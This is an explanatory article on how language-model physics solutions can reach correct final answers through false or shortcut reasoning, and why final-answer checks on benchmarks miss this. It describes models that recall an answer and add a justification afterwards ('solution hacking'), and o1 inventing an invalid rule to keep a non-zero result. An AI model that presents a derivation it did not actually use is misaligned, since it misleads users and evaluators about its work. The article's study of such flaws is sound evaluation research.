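# Physics reasoning errors behind correct final answers in language-model solutions

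## How a final-answer check works and what it cannot see

Given a physics problem, a large language model usually writes a derivation before its answer, mainly because working in steps improves the answer. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers. Most physics benchmarks mark only the answer, largely because this costs less. A program can compare two answers in seconds. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025) point out in *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* that marking a derivation takes an expert who can verify every step, accept valid methods nobody anticipated and notice subtle gaps.

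A correct answer does not guarantee a correct derivation, and this matters more as models answer more problems correctly. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists audit six benchmarks. After the physicists corrected faulty questions and marking, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol averaged 87.5% on 54 of the research-level problems in CritPt. That score does not measure how many of the derivations were sound.

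### What a trace looks like

A trace is the step-by-step solution a model writes, ending in a final answer. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected traces with a prompt that required numbered steps, one logical operation per step, the value and unit of every given quantity, and a box around the final answer.

For a concrete case, take a problem from PhysElite, a benchmark of 11,586 olympiad-level problems that Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) introduced in *PHYSELITE*. A proton in the Tevatron, a circular accelerator, reaches an energy E of 1.00 × 10⁶ MeV on an orbit of circumference L = 6436 m. The problem asks for the smallest magnetic field B that can hold the proton on the orbit. It also asks how much kinetic energy a proton needs to create an antiproton by striking a proton at rest, and whether the Tevatron beam has enough. The solution by Claude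 Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, has six steps (m is the proton's mass, e its charge, c the speed of light):

1. A proton of momentum p moves on a circle of radius r with p = eBr, and the largest orbit has r = L/2π.
2. The momentum follows from pc = √(E² − (mc²)²), with rest energy mc² = 938.3 MeV.
3. After unit conversion, B ≈ 3.26 tesla.
4. At the threshold the four final particles move together, so (E₁ + mc²)² − (p₁c)² = (4mc²)², where E₁ and p₁ belong to the incoming proton.
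5. Hence E₁ = 7mc², and the kinetic energy is 6mc² ≈ 5630 MeV.
6. The beam energy is far above 5630 MeV, so the Tevatron can make antiprotons.

Every step is right, and so are the answers.

### The rule behind the mark

A final-answer check compares only the last part of such a trace with the reference answer, the answer that the benchmark's authors hold to be correct. Write s for the trace, a(s) for its final answer and a∗ for the reference answer. The check is then

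V(s) = 1 if a(s) ≡ a∗, and V(s) = 0 otherwise.

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual scoring rule in this form, where ≡ means "is equivalent to". Most of the practical difficulty is in deciding what counts as equivalent.

A check on formulas should accept any expression mathematically equal to the reference answer, so that 1/√3 matches √3/3. A common method uses SymPy, a software library for algebra, to subtract one formula from the other and simplify the difference, and accepts the answer if the result is zero. Simplification sometimes fails to reach zero even when the formulas are equal. *ERBench* (2026), a test suite for equation-finding programs, explains that a symbolic comparison can therefore reject a correct formula but does not accept a wrong one. Evaluating both formulas at many random points is faster, but it can accept a wrong formula.

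Automatic graders sometimes reject correct answers. Ansari and colleagues describe a problem about the tension in a rope tied around three balls of weight P, where the reference answer was √6P/18 and the model's answer was P/(3√6). The two are equal, but the benchmark's automatic grader gave the model's answer zero. One remedy, used in *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026), is to send every formula that SymPy rejects to three language models and take a majority vote.

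A check on numerical answers needs a tolerance, the largest relative difference from the reference answer that it accepts. With a tolerance τ, the condition becomes |a(s) − a∗| ≤ τ|a∗|, and τ is often 0.05. Some tolerance is fair because a solver who takes the acceleration of gravity as 10 instead of 9.8 m/s² is 2% off without any mistake in the physics. But 5% is generous, and for the Tevatron field it allows anything from about 3.10 to 3.42 tesla. Yeadon and colleagues preferred to match answers to the precision that the problem warrants. Under their rule, 0.18 does not automatically agree with a reference answer of 0.175, whereas a 5% tolerance accepts it because the two differ by only 2.9%.

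In PhysElite, Xu and colleagues give each trace to three language-model judges, along with the reference answer and a reference solution. The judges accept a number within 5%, unless the problem requires an exact integer or fraction, and they accept a formula in any equivalent form. A problem with several parts counts as correct only if every part is correct. The judges see the whole derivation but are instructed to disregard intermediate steps, unit notation and formatting. Xu and colleagues also grade the steps, but that grade goes into a separate process score and cannot change the answer score.

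### Two traces, one mark

The only part of a trace s that the check V uses is its final answer a(s), so it gives the same mark to any two traces that end in the same answer, whatever their reasoning.

Suppose a second trace copies the Tevatron solution but has a plus sign in step 2, so that pc = √(E² + (mc²)²). This equation is false because it gives a proton at rest, where E = mc², a momentum of √2 mc instead of zero. At Tevatron energies, however, the rest energy is less than a thousandth of E, so its square is less than a millionth of E², and the error raises the computed field by only about nine parts in ten million. Both traces report 3.26 tesla and receive V = 1. If the problem had specified a slower proton, with a total energy of twice its rest energy, the same error would have raised the field by 29% and the check would have returned 0.

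Finding the plus sign requires step-level grading, in which a grader reads the trace and judges each step regardless of the final answer. Yeadon and colleagues had their graders look for the first false step, defined as the earliest step that asserts something false about the problem, the physics, the mathematics or the trace itself. A false remark counts even if nothing depends on it or the model corrects it later. A missing proof does not count by itself, and neither does an approach that the model honestly tries and then drops.

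With the answer and the steps judged separately, four combinations are possible.

| Final answer | Steps | V(s) | What the trace is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | No false step | 1 | A sound solution |
| Right | At least one false step | 1 | A flawed correct trace |
| Wrong | At least one false step | 0 | An ordinary failure |
| Wrong | No false step that a grader can locate | 0 | A rare case, for instance where the problem allows two readings or the reference answer is itself defective |

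The check gives only two marks to four combinations of reasoning and answer. The important loss here is the distinction between the first two rows, where sound and flawed reasoning both lead to the correct answer. Comparing the answers more carefully cannot separate these cases, because the answers are the same.

This concern predates current models. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues checked by hand the solutions that Google's Minerva model gave to 100 competition-style mathematics problems. They estimated that about 8% of the solutions with a correct answer relied on incorrect or incomplete reasoning, and 30% at the hardest of five difficulty levels. These figures include incomplete reasoning, which often would not count as an error under the rule about first false steps. In a later mathematics study, *Curing Miracle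 Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025), human experts reviewed 680 solutions to classify the ways flawed reasoning still leads to a correct answer.

### How a false step leaves the answer unchanged

That last question is the useful one for physics too, because knowing why the answer stayed correct despite a particular flaw often helps people write a better problem, while knowing only that a check can miss flaws does not.

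One can treat the final answer as the output of a function, a = f(x₁, …, xₖ), whose inputs are the claims in the steps. A false claim goes undetected if f does not depend on it, if a second false claim compensates for it, or if it changes the answer too little for the check to register. The model may also have taken the answer from somewhere else without evaluating f.

Some false statements don't affect the final answer, either because the answer doesn't depend on them or because the model later uses the correct value. Yeadon and colleagues give an example of the first kind, about a wave crossing a slab of material whose properties change with time. The model described the transmitted wave as having a fixed wavelength, but the conditions at the slab's surface fix its frequency instead. The error affects the wave's phase, and the question asked only for the amplitude. In another of their traces,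 the false claim was relevant to the question. The model stated that a certain quantum channel has Choi rank one (the rank counts the separate operators needed to describe the channel), then several steps later worked out the relevant matrix, found rank d, and continued from the correct value. Flaws like these are arguably the least worrying for someone who wants only the answer, but a student who copies out the remark about the wavelength is worse off.

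A final-answer check cannot detect errors that cancel. In a problem about a theory with two sectors, a model put the wrong number-theoretic factor into the sum for each sector. This multiplied both sums by the same extra factor, which can only be +1 or −1. The product of the two extra factors is 1, so the final expression was exactly right. A question about one sector alone would have exposed the mistake, because the sign would have been wrong about half the time.

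A final-answer check can miss an error when the answer is too coarse or the tolerance is too wide. One question asked how many eigenvalues of a certain equation, meaning the discrete values that the equation allows, lie below 14. The model argued that every non-zero eigenvalue occurs exactly twice, and it counted zero and one pair, for a total of three. The "pair" is actually two different eigenvalues, about 11.79 and 11.85, but both lie below 14, so the total is still correct. This was a load-bearing error, a false step on which the trace's argument for its final answer depends, but a whole-number count could not reveal it. If the threshold were 11.8, the correct count would be two, which is impossible if the non-zero eigenvalues come in exact pairs. The plus sign in the Tevatron example also passes the check, because its effect on the field is far smaller than any reasonable tolerance.

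**Shortcut solutions.** Ren and colleagues describe a problem about the shape of a hanging elastic rope whose natural length is zero. A hanging chain forms a catenary, but the solver was meant to derive the elastic rope's shape from the law of elasticity. Partway through analyzing the tension, the model got stuck, recalled that the answer is a parabola, and added a two-line justification afterwards. The parabola is correct. Ren and colleagues call this "solution hacking". A plainer name is "shortcut solution", meaning one that reaches the correct answer by recall, guessing or search instead of the derivation the problem tests. Such a solution may contain no false statements, so even a careful reader who looks only for false steps may pass it. If the rope's natural length were greater than zero, its shape would be different and the remembered parabola would be wrong.

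A single trace can combine several of these. A model may recall a formula, justify it with a false argument and round the result.

### What a tighter check can and cannot fix

Benchmark designers have worked hardest on avoiding coarse answers. Zhu and colleagues note that physics results are often 0, 1/2 or π regardless of the system or derivation, which makes them easy to reach by a bad argument. For the CritPt benchmark, they therefore chose quantities that depend on the details of the system, such as numbers to several decimal places or complicated formulas, and had experts set the tolerance for each problem. They also used unpublished problems, which leaves a model less to recall.

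*Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) requires the model to give its answer as a working Python function. The grader runs the function on a range of inputs and checks that each output matches the reference value to within 10⁻⁶. The paper's argument for this method is that a flawed solution would have to match by accident at every input to pass.

That argument is convincing for errors that change the answer by a definite amount, including most of the lucky numerical agreements that a 5% tolerance lets through. It is much weaker for the other cases. The surplus factors in the two-sector problem cancel for every input, so testing many inputs would still show perfect agreement. The remark about the wavelength does not affect the amplitude, so greater precision would not expose it. A correctly remembered formula matches the reference answer for every input because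 it is the same formula. In those cases the designer has to ask for a different quantity, change the problem so that the remembered result no longer applies, or have someone read the steps.

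## How often a correct answer hides a false step

The most direct count comes from Yeadon and colleagues, who collected 237 traces on hard physics questions and judged the answer and the steps separately. Of the 154 traces with a correct answer, 24 (about 16%) contained a false step. The argument for the answer depended on the false step in only two of these, or about 1% of the correct answers. Because the rate is 16% or 1% depending on which errors count as serious, interpreting either figure requires some explanation of the rubric and the labelling.

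### The questions and the traces

The questions come from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 questions hard enough that current models still failed many of them. Of these, 228 are physics questions, counting neighbouring fields such as biophysics. Yeadon and colleagues kept the 178 without images, then narrowed these to the 144 that require an exact answer, since a model can guess the answer to a multiple-choice question. They reviewed these by hand and removed 45 that did not need several steps of physical reasoning, such as questions about the exponents in little-known theories. Of the remaining 99, nine went into a pilot study and 11 more were removed during labelling, which left 79.

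Some of the 11 had more than one defensible answer. One used Basquin's law, an empirical rule for how many load cycles a metal part survives, and the result depended on the maximum number of cycles the solver assumed. The reference answer was based on 10⁷, but 10⁶ is equally standard, and a model that used it would have been marked wrong even if its reasoning was sound.

The reference answers needed repair as well. Yeadon and colleagues judged 16 of the 99 to be incorrect or unphysical, and 14 of the 79 questions they kept have corrected answers. A wrong reference answer can distort the count by making a sound solution look like a failure or giving credit to a bad one. Ansari and colleagues found the same problem in the same benchmark when they examined 98 physics questions on which the grader had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol. The question or its reference answer was defective in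 86 cases, the grader was at fault in four, and the model was wrong in eight.

GPT-5.5 from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.7 from Anthropic and Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google then each solved the 79 questions once. Any errors that labellers found in the traces were the models' own, because nobody had planted any.

### What counts as a false step

Labellers answered two independent questions about each trace: whether the final answer is correct, and which numbered step, if any, is the first to assert something false. Many cases are borderline under the definition of a first false step, and Yeadon and colleagues decided in advance how to label them.

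| What the trace contains | Does it count as an error? |
|---|---|
| A false equation, number, physical law or assumption about the problem | Yes |
| A false side remark that the answer does not use | Yes |
| A false claim that the model later corrects | Yes |
| A true but irrelevant statement | No |
| A plausible claim without a proof | No |
| A skipped derivation | Only if the step after it is wrong |
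| An approach that the model tries and then drops | No |
| A false claim made while trying that approach | Yes |

The last two rows are easy to confuse because both describe an attempt that the model abandons and that does not affect the answer. For example, a model that tries conservation of energy and drops it because it does not help has made an error only if it applied the principle incorrectly.

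The label marks the earliest false step, even if a later one does more damage. In the example given to the physicists, step 2 has a body released from a height of 2R when the problem gives R, and the trace keeps using 2R. Step 7 separately uses a wrong relative displacement, and that error determines the numerical answer. Step 2 is still the correct label, because Yeadon and colleagues considered deciding which error caused the answer to be a second, less reliable judgement.

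This rubric is therefore strict about false statements and lenient about gaps. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that asks models to derive published results in theoretical physics, is strict about gaps too, and a part can fail despite a correct final formula if the requested derivation is missing. On 63 such problems with 279 parts, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 31 parts, 20 of them for incomplete or unsupported arguments. Many such omissions would pass under the rule about false steps. The 16% figure therefore estimates the share of correct answers with at least one false statement in the derivation, and the share with any kind of defect could be higher.

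### Three sources for each label

Physicists with relevant expertise labelled 174 of the 237 traces but lacked the resources to label the rest. They returned 204 complete sets of labels for 198 different traces, including some on questions that were later dropped. At most six traces were therefore labelled by more than one physicist, so a typical human label reflects one person's judgement.

Separately, two language models debated every trace. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed labels, GPT-5.5 challenged them, and Claude replied. GPT-5.5 also labelled the trace independently. In a fifth round, Claude read the whole exchange and those independent labels, then gave a final verdict. Awkwardly, GPT-5.5 had written a third of the traces, so in those cases it was debating its own work.

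The lead author then combined the two sets of labels. Where they disagreed, the author decided without seeing whether a proposed label came from a physicist or from the debate, and consulted newer models, mainly Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6.

### The counts

| Final answer | Steps | Traces | Share of all 237 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | No false step | 130 | 55% |
| Correct | At least one false step | 24 | 10% |
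| Wrong | At least one false step | 83 | 35% |

The labellers found a false step in every solution that had a wrong answer.

Of the 154 traces with correct answers, 24 (15.6%) contain a false step. In total, 107 traces contain a false step, so checking only the final answer misses 22% of flawed traces.

The sample of 154 traces is small. If the traces were independent, a 95% interval around 15.6% would run from about 11% to 22%. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger because three traces can come from the same question. The same calculation for the two load-bearing cases gives an interval of about 0.4% to 4.6%. Yeadon and colleagues present those two cases as illustrations, not as an estimate of frequency, which seems right.

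Some of the 130 traces in the top row may also be shortcut solutions of the kind Ren and colleagues describe, which pass this rubric if they contain no false statement.

*Could an Artificial-Intelligence agent pass an introductory physics course?* (2023) offers a rough comparison. A physics instructor reviewed ChatGPT's solutions to a first-semester mechanics exam. ChatGPT scored 14 out of 30 points on its answers alone, and on five questions it reached the correct answer through flawed reasoning. If each question carried one point, that is more than a third of the correct answers. The 2026 figure is lower on much harder questions, which suggests improvement, but I would not infer a trend because the 2023 result comes from one instructor marking one exam for partial credit, while the 2026 figure comes from a search for any false statement.

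### The role of the false step

Yeadon and colleagues also sorted the 24 flawed correct traces by how the error related to the answer. In eight, the error was in an exploratory branch or the model repaired it. In seven, it was in a supplementary claim that the answer did not need. Another seven contained numerical or algebraic errors that did not change the requested result. The remaining two contained errors in steps that the answer depended on.

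The false claim about Choi rank is an example of a repaired error. A quantum channel is a general mathematical description of a process acting on a quantum system. The channel in the question maps states of a d-level system to states of an n-level system and has Choi rank r, meaning that it takes r operators to describe. Its complementary channel describes what information, if any, leaks into the surroundings. The question asked for the largest possible Choi rank of the complementary channel, which is min(n, rd).

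The model falsely claimed that the complement of an isometry has rank one. An isometry is a channel with r = 1 that leaks nothing, so its complement discards the input. Discarding a system with d levels takes d operators, one for each level, so the correct rank is d. The model's later calculation contradicted its claim by giving the d × d identity matrix, which has rank d. The final formula also gives d, since an isometry requires n ≥ d and min(n, d) is then d. No change to the question would reliably expose a slip like this, because the model has the right value by the time it answers.

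In the supplementary kind, by contrast, the model never detects the false step. In the time-varying slab problem, a slab of thickness L has the same impedance as its surroundings, so its surfaces reflect nothing. The requested amplitude is Ae^(−αL/c), where A is the incoming amplitude, c the speed of light and α a rate that describes how the slab changes. The model treats the wavelength λ as fixed, which also fixes the wavenumber k = 2π/λ = ω/c, where ω is the angular frequency.

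The wavenumber stays fixed when a uniform medium changes everywhere at the same moment. Here, though, the wave enters through a surface in space, and the exact field has no single wavenumber. The amplitude formula contains neither k nor ω, but a question about the phase would have exposed the error.

The third group includes the two extra number-theoretic factors that cancelled in the two-sector problem. One of the two errors that the answer depended on was the count of eigenvalues below 14. The other was in a question about a violin's bridge mute, where the model reasoned from the wrong quantity but still got the direction of the change right.

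These roles make it possible to recompute the rate for different purposes.

| Errors that count | Traces | Share of 154 correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Any false step | 24 | 16% |
| All except repaired or exploratory errors | 16 | 10% |
| Only robust numerical or algebraic errors and load-bearing errors | 9 | 6% |
| Only load-bearing errors | 2 | 1% |

None of the 24 errors matters to a user who needs only the answer to the question as posed. A student learning from the derivation has reason to care about the 10%, and also the 16% if they copy a false claim before reaching its correction. The 6% is probably the relevant figure for someone adapting the derivation to a similar problem, because an algebraic slip that was harmless here may lead to a wrong answer there.

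The last row could be too low. Labellers recorded only the first false step, which is not always the decisive one, as the example with the two heights shows. A trace that opens with a harmless false remark and later makes an error in a step the answer depends on could therefore be counted among the supplementary cases. How often this happened among the 24 is unknown.

### How far to trust the labels

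Labellers agree steadily less as the judgement gets finer. Yeadon and colleagues measured agreement among six annotators in the pilot, and between the physicists and the debate in the main study.

| Judgement | Pilot annotators | Physicists and debate |
|---|---|---|
| Is the final answer correct? | 93% | 95.6% |
| Does the trace contain an error? | 86% | 79.3% |
| Which step is the first false one? | 43% | 51.4% |

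Choosing a step at random would have matched about 15% of the time in the main study, so 51.4% is well above chance, but two careful readings of a flawed trace still led to different steps about half the time. In the pilot, agreement rose to 64% when Yeadon and colleagues counted neighbouring steps as a match. Some of the disagreement is probably harmless, because an error often develops over two adjacent steps, and either is a reasonable place to mark it. But the step chosen by the physicists, the step chosen through the debate and the final label all matched on only 19 traces.

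The middle row is the one that matters for the 16% figure. Agreement of 79.3% over 174 traces means that the physicists and the debate disagreed about whether there was any error in roughly 36 of them. That is more than the 24 traces in the whole study that had a correct answer but flawed reasoning. The disagreements were probably mostly over traces with correct answers, since a labeller who knows that an answer is wrong also knows that the trace contains an error. If all of them were, and if the 174 traces had the same mix of right and wrong answers as the full set, then the physicists and the debate agreed on only about two thirds of the traces with correct answers.

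This helps explain why the lead author had to settle so many of these cases. The author's decision set the label for 42 of all 237 traces (18%), but for 16 of the 24 flawed correct traces (two thirds). Yeadon and colleagues describe the 16 as decisions about the location of the error, so for some of them both sources may have agreed that an error existed and differed only on the step. Even so, the labels for the most interesting group in the study rest largely on one person's judgement, however well the author hid the source of each proposal.

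The labellers also had access to the reference answer. Someone who knows that a derivation reaches the right answer may read it more charitably and miss a subtle error, which would make 24 an undercount. Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge this, and their own test of model graders gives some reason to worry, because the answer they supplied strongly swayed the graders' verdict on the steps.

The treatment of exploratory reasoning could instead have made the estimated rate too high. It caused more disagreement than anything else in the pilot discussions, and a different rubric would be most likely to exclude the eight repaired or exploratory errors. Given both concerns, it seems reasonable to estimate that between 10% and 20% of these models' correct answers came with a false statement. The claim that load-bearing errors are much rarer than harmless ones seems more reliable than any exact rate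 for them.

### No rate yet for each kind of physics flaw

None of this gives the proportion of correct answers that hide a particular kind of physics mistake, such as a misapplied conservation law or an unjustified approximation. Yeadon and colleagues tried to collect such data. In the pilot, annotators also chose a category for each error, but 74.5% of their 98 choices fell into two of the categories. Responses to a companion question about the coherence of the trace varied even less, with 92.2% of 103 judgements giving the same value. Yeadon and colleagues dropped both questions from the main study. The four roles don't provide this information either, because they describe an error's effect on the answer rather than the kind of physics mistake.

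*LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of model solutions for testing automatic error detectors, provides the nearest substitute. It includes 392 physics solutions by 15 models, all older than the ones above. Three annotators with degrees in the subject marked and classified the first error in each solution. Of the physics errors, 44.1% were logical, meaning that the step's conclusion did not follow. Another 19.6% introduced false outside knowledge, 18.4% were miscalculations, and 12.3% contradicted the information in the problem.

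These shares don't measure how often a correct answer hides a false step, mainly because they pool solutions with correct and incorrect answers. Sun and colleagues also chose the solutions so that roughly half would contain an error, so the 179 flawed ones don't show how common errors are. The error types are generic too, and a conservation law applied where it fails could reasonably count as false knowledge or as bad logic. The agreement figures look much better than those of Yeadon and colleagues, but all three annotators agreed on 87.2% of the physics solutions only after up to two rounds in which they saw each other's labels and reasons, and after Sun and colleagues had discarded about 15% of solutions overall.

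Xu and colleagues used categories closer to physics to sort 100 incorrect answers by Claude Opus 4.6 to olympiad problems. They found that 31% came from misreading the physical situation, 25% from misapplied laws and 18% from algebra errors. The errors behind correct answers may not follow the same mix.

Suppose that errors of type k occur at rate mₖ and leave the final answer correct with probability sₖ. Type k's share of the errors is then proportional to mₖsₖ among correct answers and to mₖ(1 − sₖ) among wrong ones. As an invented example, suppose models misapply a law in 100 traces and make a false side remark in 100 others, and the answer is still correct in 5% of the first group and 95% of the second. The wrong answers then contain 95 misapplied laws and 5 false remarks, and the correct answers contain the reverse. A study that used only wrong answers to estimate the mix of errors in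 correct ones would get it backwards. The real numbers are surely less extreme, but the errors in the 24 flawed traces with correct answers are heavily weighted towards types that can leave the answer correct.

Studies of newer models have the same limitation. Zhang and colleagues classify errors only in the parts that a model failed. Across 209 pairs of responses, calculation errors fell from 123 to 67 when models could use tools, while conceptual errors stayed at a similar level. Better computation alone therefore does not seem to remove the flaws most specific to physics. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026), which tests models on quantum field theory, also classifies only incorrect responses. Conceptual errors dominate among the weaker models but are uncommon among the stronger ones, which more often miscalculate, answer a different question or substitute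 a familiar textbook result.

No later study appears to have repeated the count of false steps behind correct answers on models newer than GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but answer scores have kept rising. Those three models reached a correct answer on 65% of their traces. On a corrected set of 116 physics questions from the same benchmark, with tools available, Ansari and colleagues report 78.7% for GPT-5.6-Sol and 75.7% for Claude Fable 5. In the quantum field theory test, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 98.7%. At that level very few wrong answers remain to classify, so learning more about a model's physics errors requires reading the solutions with correct final answers.

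## Conservation laws and other principles applied where they do not hold

Laws of physics hold only under certain conditions. Mechanical energy is constant if only forces such as gravity do work, and a system's momentum is constant if no net external force acts on it. A model can invoke such a law, skip or misstate the condition, and still reach the correct answer. This can happen because the equation it takes from the law is true in that problem for another reason, or because the question requires an answer so coarse that the misapplied law and the right one give the same result.

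### A cylinder that rolls without slipping

Take an invented example. A solid cylinder of mass m and radius R starts from rest and rolls without slipping down a slope of angle θ, descending a height h. The question asks for its speed v at the bottom, and the trace has four steps:

1. There is no friction, so energy is conserved.
2. The potential energy turns into energy of forward motion and of rotation, so mgh = ½mv² + ½Iω², where I is the moment of inertia and ω the angular speed.
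3. A solid cylinder has I = ½mR², and rolling without slipping means ω = v/R.
4. Hence mgh = ¾mv², and v = √(4gh/3).

The answer and steps 2 to 4 are correct, but step 1 is false and conflicts with step 3. Without friction, the only forces on the cylinder would be gravity and the push of the slope. Both act along lines through the cylinder's axis, so neither can start it turning. It would slide down without rotating and reach √(2gh), about 22% faster than if it rolled.

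Along the slope, mg sinθ − f = ma, where f is the friction force and a is the acceleration. About the axis, fR = Ia/R, so f = ½ma. Together these equations give a = ⅔g sinθ and f = ⅓mg sinθ.

Energy conservation holds anyway because this is static friction. It acts on the part of the cylinder that touches the slope, and that part is momentarily at rest, so the force does no work. Over the descent, friction takes mgh/3 from the forward motion and adds the same amount to the rotation. The energy equation in step 2 includes the kinetic energy of both motions, so it needs no friction term.

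Some changes to the question would expose the false step and others would not.

| Change to the question | Correct answer | Answer from the trace's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| New values of m, R, θ or h | √(4gh/3) | √(4gh/3) |
| Ask what share of the energy is rotational | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Ask for the friction force | ⅓mg sinθ | 0 |
| Ask for the speed on a frictionless slope | √(2gh) | √(4gh/3) |
| Let the cylinder slip (θ = 45°, friction coefficient 0.2) | √(1.6gh) | √(4gh/3) |

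Changing the numbers doesn't expose the error, because the formula is correct whenever the cylinder rolls without slipping. The question has to be one whose answer depends on the friction. Even then, a follow-up question tests the model more than it tests the original trace. A model that carelessly wrote "there is no friction" may well calculate the friction force correctly when asked, but its first derivation would still contain a false step.

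Whether a grader catches the error also depends on how much the model writes. Under the rubric of Yeadon and colleagues, step 1 is an error, but "energy is conserved" with no explanation would have passed. A grader who reads every line of a terse trace can therefore miss the same misunderstanding.

Graders sometimes disagree about how fully a solution must state the conditions for using a formula. Xu and colleagues describe a problem in which two identical balls, at temperatures T₀ and 2T₀, exchange heat until both reach 3T₀/2. Dolphin-Mistral-24B, a fairly small open model, calculated each ball's entropy change as mc ln(T_f/T_i), where m is the ball's mass, c is its specific heat, and T_i and T_f are its initial and final temperatures, and correctly found a total of mc ln(9/8). The formula comes from adding up heat divided by temperature along a reversible path. It still applies to this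 irreversible exchange because the entropy change depends only on the initial and final states. GPT-5.2, acting as a judge, gave the step half credit because the solution did not explain the reversible path, while a human expert gave it full credit.

The expert's mark seems right, since nothing in the step is false. But a trace that called the heat exchange itself reversible would reach the same answer, mc ln(9/8), from a false claim. That claim would also contradict the answer, because a reversible process leaves the total entropy of an isolated system unchanged.

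### A collision solved with momentum alone

A law can also hold but be too weak to establish the conclusion. Suppose a ball with speed u hits an identical ball at rest, head-on and elastically, so the total kinetic energy is the same afterwards. A trace reads "momentum is conserved, so the first ball stops and the second leaves with speed u". The answer is correct, but momentum conservation gives only v₁ + v₂ = u for the two final velocities. Two balls that stick together and move off at u/2 also satisfy this equation.

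The missing condition is energy conservation, v₁² + v₂² = u². Squaring the momentum equation and subtracting the energy equation leaves v₁v₂ = 0, so one ball must be at rest. It must be the first ball, because the collision sets the second moving.

Making the second ball heavier would expose the gap in the reasoning, but changing u would not. If the second ball has three times the mass of the first, transferring all the momentum would leave the first ball at rest and send the second off at u/3. The first ball actually rebounds at u/2, and the second moves forward at u/2.

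### Cases in which physicists found the flaw

The two load-bearing errors behind correct answers in the study by Yeadon and colleagues both involve an argument that does not support its conclusion.

One such error occurred in the count of eigenvalues below 14, a question from a Kaluza-Klein theory, in which space has extra dimensions too small to see. A field that extends into these dimensions looks like a series of particles with different masses in ordinary space. The eigenvalues belong to an equation on the extra dimensions and determine those masses. In this question, the particles have spin 2, as the graviton does.

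The model used an argument from supersymmetric quantum mechanics, which factors the operator in an equation as A†A and compares it with its partner AA†. If A†Aψ = λψ and λ is not zero, applying A to both sides shows that Aψ solves the partner equation with the same λ. The two equations therefore share all their non-zero eigenvalues. Here the partner equation had the same potential as the original, shifted along the extra dimension. The model concluded that every non-zero eigenvalue of the original equation occurs exactly twice.

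That does not follow, because two equations can share their eigenvalues even if neither has a repeated eigenvalue. Yeadon and colleagues note that the model also used a wrong frequency later in the argument. The count was still correct because the two eigenvalues in the supposed pair, about 11.79 and 11.85, are both below 14.

A threshold between the two eigenvalues, such as 11.82, would expose the error. But only thresholds between 11.79 and 11.85 would work, about 0.4% of the range from 0 to 14, so a question writer who did not already suspect the pairing would be very unlikely to choose one. Asking for the gap between the eigenvalues would also expose the error, because the model's argument implies that the gap is exactly zero. Asking for the larger eigenvalue would not help under a 5% tolerance, since the two values differ by only 0.5%.

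A stronger version of the argument is valid. Suppose the extra dimension is a circle and a shift halfway round it turns A into −A†. Then applying A and shifting halfway round turns a solution ψ into another solution with the same λ, and doing this twice gives −λψ. If the new solution were only a real multiple of ψ, doing it twice could not produce a negative factor. The new solution must therefore be a different one, so the non-zero eigenvalues come in exact pairs. The reported values imply that the question does not meet this condition, but the gap is only 0.5%, so the precision of the numerical calculation is worth checking. If the pairs are exact, the pairing is true and the trace's remaining error is the wrong frequency.

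In the other case, the language model had to identify which parameters of a model of a violin change when a mute is put on the bridge, and whether the last one in the group (μ, a₂, f₂) goes up or down. It answered that f₂, a resonance frequency, goes down, reasoning that a₂, an amplitude, decreases. The frequency does go down, but because the mute adds mass. An oscillator with stiffness k and mass m has frequency √(k/m)/2π, which falls as m increases.

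When a question asks only whether a quantity rises or falls, an argument about the wrong quantity has a good chance of giving the right answer. Asking for the size of the change would remove most of that luck. For example, if the vibrating mass rises by 10% and the stiffness stays the same, the frequency falls by about 4.7%, a number that cannot be derived from an argument about amplitude.

A similar substitution did lead to a wrong answer in an example from Xu and colleagues. The problem was to find how the peak energy density of thermal radiation per unit wavelength depends on the temperature T. The peak is proportional to T⁵, but Claude Opus 4.6 applied the T⁴ scaling that the Stefan-Boltzmann law gives for the total energy density. The same argument would have produced a correct answer if the question had been only whether the peak rises with temperature.

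In an older case, a correct answer was supported by a rule that is never valid. *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (Chung, Gao et al., 2025) examined solutions to theoretical physics problems, including some by OpenAI's o1. In one, o1 derived an expression containing the factor (1 + γ₅)(1 − γ₅), where γ₅ is a matrix whose square is 1. The factor equals 1 − γ₅² = 0, so the whole expression vanishes. The solution required a non-zero result, and instead of looking for its earlier mistake, o1 wrote that the two brackets had to stay separate to avoid the zero. One of its several attempts still ended in the correct answer, which Chung and colleagues attribute to guessing or recall. A problem whose correct answer is zero would be a good test of such a rule.

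### When the same habit gives a wrong answer

Ansari and colleagues looked for patterns in 45 questions on which GPT-5.6-Sol gave at most one accepted answer in four attempts. One recurring failure was applying a correct principle or published result outside its scope. The physics is close to that of the cases above, but here the mistake led to wrong final answers.

In one problem, a projectile explodes in flight, and all four attempts applied a centre-of-mass argument to where the fragments land. While the fragments are in the air, their centre of mass follows the path of the unexploded projectile, if air resistance is ignored. But fragments can land at different times. Once one hits the ground, the ground exerts a force on it, and the centre of mass leaves the original path.

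A simplified version shows when the argument works. Suppose a shell breaks into two equal pieces at the top of its flight, at height H, while moving horizontally at speed u. If it had not broken, it would have landed a horizontal distance uT from that point, where T = √(2H/g) is the fall time.

- If the explosion drives the pieces apart horizontally, both take the time T to fall. The average of their landing positions is uT, as the centre-of-mass argument predicts.
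- If the explosion drives one piece up and the other down, each with a vertical speed w, they land at different times. The average is then uT√(1 + w²/2gH), which for w² = 2gH is 41% further than the argument predicts.

A model that always averages the landing positions would get the first version right and the second wrong. The first version therefore cannot show whether the model has considered the landing times.

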